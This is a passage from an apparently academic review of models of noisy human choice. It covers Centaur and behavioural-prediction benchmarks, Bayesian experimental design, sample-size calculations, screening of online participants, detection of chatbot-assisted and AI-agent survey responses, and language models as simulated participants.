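The estimate is much less reliable for new experiments. On 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, a far wider range. A 14-billion-parameter language model with no training on human choices scored 0.869. Only three of the fourteen models trained on the 160 experiments in Psych-101 beat that score, although all fourteen had easily beaten the same language model on familiar experiments.

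These results also make it harder to tell what Centaur's tests on new experiments measure. The magic-carpet task differed from a task in the training data mainly in its story, and the three-option task mainly in the number of options. Transferring to tasks this similar is much easier than transferring to a task with a different structure.

### Benchmarks with many tasks

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested seven open models and one commercial model on 24 tasks. Some of the models return a choice without writing out any reasoning. Another is Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur.

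In the horizon task, the best open model predicted people's choices with a cross-entropy of 0.408, and a Rescorla–Wagner model fitted to just 25 people scored 0.400. The difference is tiny: the models typically assigned probabilities of 66.5% and 67.0% to the choices people made. Namazova and colleagues had also fitted a model to 25 of the 31 people in this experiment, which left only six for testing. If Hou used the same division, chance could easily account for the difference. A version of Anthropic's Claude did slightly better than both models, scoring 0.390.

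Still, a formula with a few parameters and data from 25 people matched models with billions of parameters. Minitaur, which scored 0.409, had even trained on data from other participants in the same experiment.

The horizon task was typical. Hou scored predictions of human responses in nine tasks, and in eight of them a reference made for that task did better than every open model. In card sorting, for example, the reference scored 0.840 and the best open model scored 1.344, barely better than the 1.386 expected from guessing. The comparison is sometimes unfair to the open models, because Hou had no separate test participants for some of the references.

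Hou also compared how well models performed a task with how well they predicted people doing it. Among the open models, the one that sorted cards most accurately on its own, with 32% of its choices correct, predicted people worse than random guessing did. Being good at a task doesn't guarantee that a model can predict where people will go wrong, and models of near-perfect play had the same problem in Overcooked.

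Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger benchmark, *COGGYM*, from 258 experiments in 100 papers and tested 50 language models on it. The experiments concern everyday reasoning, such as deciding who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident. Many have no correct answer, so Wu and colleagues compared each model's average answers with people's average answers.

Their main score is R², the squared correlation between the two sets of averages. A score of 1 means the model's average answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's. They used the agreement between two halves of the human participants as a ceiling.

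| Type of experiment | Best model | Two halves of the human group |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models did better, but they improved much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and programming. The gap between the columns shows that a second group of people could predict most of what the models missed, so that part was not random disagreement between participants.

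A model whose ratings were always half as far from the middle of the scale as people's would still get an R² of 1, which is a weakness of the measure that matters for models of noise. R² also ignores disagreement between people. Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers from the same model varied very little, so they asked the models to predict the distribution of people's answers and scored those predictions separately.

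*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, consistently made the model worse at predicting human choices. This held across model families, sizes and training objectives. The paper also introduces Psych-201, a collection 3.5 times as large as Psych-101, with more varied experiments and participants.

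### From good predictions to an explanation

Several critics argue that Centaur would not explain human thought even if it predicted every choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism and concludes that it can lead to a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference that Centaur shares people's mental processes because it matches their behaviour.

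Binz and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. They do not seem to have published a reply to Liu and Ding. Live Science asked them about that study for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they had not answered when the article appeared.

Their original study does include an example of how Centaur could help produce an explanation. In an earlier experiment with fewer than 100 participants, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. From the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only if there is a tie.

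Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur. They used a score called AIC, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. They then examined the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all ten, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. This led to a new formula for a product's reward:

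$$R = w\left(x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_3 + \tfrac{1}{8}x_4\right) + (1-w)\left(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4\right)$$

Each *x* is 1 for a positive rating and 0 otherwise, with the most reliable expert first, and *w* sets how much reliability matters. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two worst experts like product B. With *w* = 0.7, A is worth 1.00 and B is worth 0.86. At β = 5, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 67% of people will choose A. The original rule only counts positive ratings, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 2, and with the same β it predicts that less than 1% of people will choose A.

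The new formula had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. It keeps the ordinary Boltzmann form of noise, so the improvement came entirely from correcting the reward. But Binz and colleagues designed it after looking at the same people's choices, so it still needs a test on new participants.

They also fitted *w* and β to each person separately, which they had not done for the cognitive models in the main comparison. With these two parameters per person, the model matched Centaur here, which is another reason to think that individual fits would reduce Centaur's lead elsewhere.

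### Individuals and countries

An average can describe a group accurately without describing anyone in it. In the two-step task, some people only repeat choices that were rewarded, others only plan ahead, and others do both. A model fitted to the average would predict that everyone does both. Centaur's simulated sessions reproduced all three patterns, which Binz and colleagues count as evidence that Centaur models a population and not just its average member.

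We cannot tell from a simulated population which kind of person is making a particular choice. Psych-101 leaves out most information about its participants, such as age, personality and income, so Centaur can learn about someone only from their choices during the session. Binz and colleagues want to add this information to later versions. They also acknowledge that their participants come mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, although Psych-101 includes some international studies.

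The best-known international test of a theory of choice is *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020). Ruggeri and colleagues gave the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article on prospect theory to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, with the amounts converted into local currencies. The original results held for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often weaker.

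Most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but they prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so under expected utility theory their preference should stay the same. Prospect theory attributes the reversal to the extra weight people give to certainty.

Agreement about which option most people prefer supports the theory's account of value but is little evidence about noise. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 60% in another choose the same gamble. If both groups value the gambles alike, β is about 3.4 times as high in the first group as in the second. A model fitted in the first country would predict the right majority in the second, but it would put the chance that any one person chooses that gamble at 80% instead of 60%.

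## Collecting human data for these tests

The β estimated from an experiment depends partly on how the experimenter ran it. If one group of people seems noisier than another, the two groups may think differently, or the noisier group's experimenter may have paid less, written vaguer instructions or removed fewer careless participants.

### Deciding what participants should want

Researchers can set the reward by paying for points. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* describes online experiments that paid people 50 cents plus 2 cents for each rewarded trial. The average bonus over 300 trials was $3.61. In the practice round, the three options gave a reward 20%, 30% and 70% of the time. At rates like these, picking the best option instead of the second best earns an extra 0.8 cents per trial on average. A participant might reasonably decide that this isn't worth much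 thought, and fitting a Boltzmann model to her choices would then produce a low β, even if she would choose well for a larger sum.

Experimenters can also teach a reward by telling people what to aim for. In *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, participants learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred. They were told to win as many points as possible, but the points were never converted into money. This approach is cheap, but it works only if people care about the score and remember the rules. If someone in the delivery task thinks brick road costs $1 per cell instead of $2, she may choose perfectly by the rewards she remembers, yet some of her choices will still count as errors under the model. Experimenters can catch such mistakes by testing people on the rules, but excluding those who fail also removes people who find the task hard,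 so the remaining participants will probably look less noisy than the general public.

Studying people's own goals is most realistic, since a robot in someone's home would have to infer those. But then the experimenter doesn't know the reward. People's goals also differ, and using one reward function for everyone makes those differences look like noise. A control group, like the one in the route experiment, doesn't solve this problem. Recording many choices from each person solves it but makes sessions longer.

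### Choosing problems on which the models disagree

A random sample of problems shows how well a model predicts ordinary choices, but it is an inefficient way to compare models, because rival models often make nearly the same predictions. For example, choices in which the better option is worth 1 point more can't distinguish the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 from the model in which people guess 54% of the time.

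In Bayesian experimental design, the experimenter calculates in advance how much each problem is likely to reveal about which model is right. She first gives each model a starting probability, here 50%. She then considers a problem, say one in which the better option is worth 3 points more. The Boltzmann model predicts a 95% chance that a participant picks the better option and the guessing model predicts 73%, so she expects 84%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the Boltzmann model rises from 50% to 57% if the participant picks the better option and falls to 15% if the participant picks the worse one.

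The value of the problem is its expected information gain, which averages the change in belief over everything a participant might do:

$$U(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(m \mid y, d)}{p(m)}\right]$$

Here *d* is the problem, *y* is the participant's choice and *m* is the true model. The result is in bits, and one bit would be enough to identify which of two equally likely models is true.

| Advantage of the better option | Boltzmann model | Guessing model | Expected gain per choice |
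|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 73% | 0 bits |
| 3 points | 95% | 73% | 0.07 bits |
| 5 points | 99% | 73% | 0.13 bits |

The experimenter repeats the calculation for every candidate problem and runs the one with the highest gain. She can then update the probabilities and start again. To estimate β instead of comparing models, she replaces *m* with β.

For complicated models, the exact calculation can take too long to be practical. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) approximates it with a neural network trained on simulated choices. Valentin and colleagues applied the method to a task in which people choose repeatedly among three options and learn how often each one gives a reward. The optimised reward chances were better for identifying which model described each person than the randomly drawn chances researchers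 often use, both in simulations and with online participants. Valentin and colleagues warn that people may notice when an experiment adapts to their choices, and then behave differently.

Experts don't necessarily find the most informative design by intuition. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, studied a game in which only the first of two players knows which of two payoff tables applies. She can stop, which gives both players 1, or let the second player choose, in which case the highest possible payoff is A. Fifty-five researchers suggested the value of A they thought would best separate the models. Their most common answer was 6, but the calculated optimum was close to 2, which is also cheaper.

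Balietti and colleagues then ran five versions of the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 14 people in each. The versions with A = 2 and A = 3.33, which the calculation had rated highly informative, separated the models most clearly. The model that fitted best overall did not fit best at A = 6, so people may play differently when the stakes rise. They later added a model of simple reinforcement learning, which described the data better than any of the original three. The design calculation could not have suggested this model, because the calculation compares only the models the experimenter gives it.

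*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to planning. In the task, an agent loses a point per click to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree, then picks a path through it. The agents looked one, two or three steps ahead, and the researchers looked for trees that would reveal this limit. All the agents were simulated and chose by the Boltzmann formula, so the results show what the method can do when its model of behaviour is correct, but not how well it works with people.

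On trees two levels deep, the program did no better than guessing among the three limits. On trees three, four, five and six levels deep, it was right 60%, 65%, 69% and 72% of the time. When the agents also differed in memory, trees of three or four levels gave the most information per click, which matters if participants' time is limited. Preferring deeper trees gave the same ranking as the elaborate calculation, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to the small range of trees they compared.

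One of their results is probably an artefact. They report that, on the shallowest tree, the program perfectly identified agents with the shortest foresight and the smallest memory. But across all six kinds of agent, it was right only a sixth of the time on that tree, so it seems to have given the same answer whatever the agent did.

Problems chosen to be informative are deliberately unusual. They help show which model is better but can exaggerate how much the difference matters in ordinary choices, so measuring completeness still requires a representative sample of problems.

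### How many people each problem needs

Suppose a share *p* of a population would choose option A, and *n* people drawn at random each choose once. The standard error of the observed share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%. To keep it within five percentage points, the experimenter needs:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2$$

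That means 385 people for each problem. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many. Xu and Malkin (2026) paid each participant $1.25 for a five-minute survey in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. At that rate, 385 people would cost about $480, plus the platform's fees.

Telling two predictions apart can take far fewer people or far more, depending on the gap between them. If the first model predicts *p*₀ and the second *p*₁, the number is:

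$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

This gives a 5% risk of rejecting the first prediction when it is true, and an 80% chance of rejecting it when the second is true.

| Two predictions | People needed |
|---|---|
| 73% and 95% | about 23 |
| 60% and 70% | about 180 |
| 60% and 65% | about 740 |
| 60% and 62% | about 4,700 |

Asking each person several times is cheaper, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between any two is 0.3, ten answers carry as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The experimenter then needs 143 people giving ten answers each, instead of 385 giving one each. Simple calculations like these no longer work in tasks where people learn from one choice to the next. *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* (Schreiber, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes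 a way to check in advance how strong the evidence from such an experiment is likely to be.

Sampling error also sets a floor under every model's measured error. If a model predicts *q* and the true share is *p*, its expected squared error against the observed share is:

$$(q - p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The second term remains even when the prediction is perfect. With *p* = 70% and 16 people each choosing once, it is 0.013. If two models have true squared errors of 0.002 and 0.004, their measured errors will be about 0.015 and 0.017, so the second model looks only 13% worse, although its true error is twice as large. With 385 people, it looks 79% worse.

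The floor is the same for all models, so on average it doesn't change the difference between their errors. An experimenter who can collect 10,000 choices could therefore compare models using 625 problems with 16 people each, even though each share would be imprecise. To find out how close a single model is to the truth, the experimenter could instead use about 26 problems with 385 people each, which would give much more precise shares.

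### Careless and experienced participants

It is hard to screen out people who aren't trying without also excluding some who are. The foraging experiments accepted only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks. In a practice round of 25 trials, participants also had to switch options at least twice and win more than 42% of the time. The researchers chose this threshold so that people choosing at random would rarely pass. But the three options win 40% of the time on average, so a random chooser would get the 11 wins needed to pass about 41% of the time. Requiring 15 wins would let through only 3% of random choosers, but it would also exclude 10% of people who picked the best option on every trial, and more of those who needed time to find it.

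Screening people on the same choices that will later test the model makes them look less noisy than they are. Suppose everyone has β = 1 and makes ten choices in which one option is worth 1 point more. If the experimenter drops everyone who picked the better option fewer than seven times, 27% of participants are dropped, and the rest picked it 80% of the time. The fitted β is about 1.4, even though the dropped participants were only unlucky. Screening on a separate practice round avoids this error, but the fitted β still describes only people who can pass the screening.

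Researchers disagree about how many online participants give usable answers. *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) disputes an earlier estimate that 2.6% do, calling it unusually low. The paper argues that researchers can't leave quality control to the platforms, whose interests differ from theirs.

Many participants are also very experienced. In a survey of Prolific users reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, 40% had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined 712,930 submissions from 408 Prolific workers, or about 1,750 each. Such people may recognise attention checks and may have practised the task in another experiment, so a β fitted to them could be too high for beginners.

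The pool of participants is also narrow. Sehgal and colleagues counted about 102,000 active Prolific workers in the United States, 54,000 in Britain and 13,000 in Canada. A replication that recruits from the same website gets people from the same few countries, and may include some who took part in the original study.

### Answers from AI tools

Some participants let a chatbot answer for them. If the chatbot always picks the better option and everyone else has β = 1, the fitted β rises to 1.01 when chatbot answers make up 1% of the data, to 1.13 at 9%, and to 2.9 at 80%. A script that clicks at random lowers the fitted β.

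The most direct measurement comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.00% of submissions, with no detectable increase over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of these submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so ChatGPT use can affect an experiment even if it asks for no written answers. The true rate for Prolific could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the study could not track, or lower, because the study included only people who used ChatGPT every week.

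Studies with written answers find more signs of chatbot use. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants for *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*. About 9% submitted text they did not appear to have typed. They scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a check that removes only poor performers would keep them. Asher and colleagues estimate that this much undetected cheating can shrink measured effects by 10% and increase the required sample by up to 30%.

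The platform makes a large difference. Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on two platforms in summer 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but had no way to confirm it.

Fully automated participants are a separate problem. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected AI agents in 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than like chatbots. Differences in quality between human participants on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers did.

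Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded this study and built its detector, which outside researchers can't test. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives higher figures, with between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failing its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed may have been careless humans, since people may pay less attention online.

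AI agents can complete behavioural tasks as well as surveys. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* presents videos of bots completing three typical tasks. The researchers had earlier suspected bots in their own data because of odd response times, but they now accept Chetverikov's (2026) objection, in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, that such response times do not prove that bots took part.

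Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and found no sign that they had. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but also lowered the quality of the data. Keystroke records can reveal pasted text, but they are little help when participants answer with a single click.

In choice experiments, checking participants may work better than checking individual answers. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining warning signs from many studies, because removing the 5% of workers who used ChatGPT most would have cut the assisted share from 1.00% to 0.40%. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, propose a preliminary study open to many people, then a main study for those who gave good answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) looks for patterns across a person's whole set of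 answers. In a test of noisy-rational models, filters like these could also remove people who choose in unusual ways, which is some of the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure.

### Long, physical and interactive tasks

A robot arm or a driving simulator usually takes one person at a time. Running one-hour sessions for 385 people would take an experimenter nearly ten full-time weeks, and paying the participants alone would cost about $5,800 at Xu and Malkin's effective rate of $15 an hour. These demands help explain why only 12 people guided the robot arm in the route study and only seven took part in the study with slippery controls. With 12 people, the margin of error around a share of 50% is 28 percentage points.

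In interactive tasks, one person leaving can spoil several other people's data. Balietti and colleagues recruited 14 people for each group instead of the planned 10, and replaced anyone who dropped out with a bot. They then had to discard choices made by the bot, by anyone matched with it, and by anyone matched with a person who had already played with it.

People also learn during a long session. Suppose β is 0.5 in the first half and 1.5 in the second. When one option is worth 1 point more, people choose it 62% of the time in the first half and 82% in the second. A model fitted to the whole session gives β = 0.94, which is wrong for both halves. If the hard problems all come last, learning can also hide their difficulty. Randomising the order of the problems prevents this on average. Fatigue has the opposite effect to learning, and models of choice usually leave it out, but short sessions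 limit it.

Ethics review also limits how researchers collect data. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record keystrokes, mouse movements and IP addresses, and they paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. Experimenters can't ethically ask people to risk a real crash, so they study dangerous driving in simulators, where people may take more risks because a crash does no harm. Valentin and colleagues argue for informative experiments on ethical as well as economic grounds, and the argument is especially strong when each session demands a lot from the participant.

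### Simulated participants

Language models could replace some participants very cheaply. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using 9,831 problems from choices13k. They asked several models from 2024 to predict what a person would choose, then compared the predictions with people's choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

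When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the expected-value rule, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to make the choices itself, the correlation was similar (0.90). Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' answers were noisier but still only moderately related to people's choices, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

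GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, so they were more useful than the expected-value rule. But they were little help in measuring noise. In a check on 1,000 decisions, models that reasoned step by step gave the same answer every time, even at a setting meant to produce variety, so a β fitted to their answers would be far too high. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

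Newer models may do better, although post-training tends to make language models worse at predicting people. An experimenter might also miss the problem when reading the simulated answers. In a second task, Liu and colleagues compared what GPT-4o and people inferred about someone's preferences from that person's choices. The two sets correlated at 0.97, because people also assume that others are more rational than they really are.
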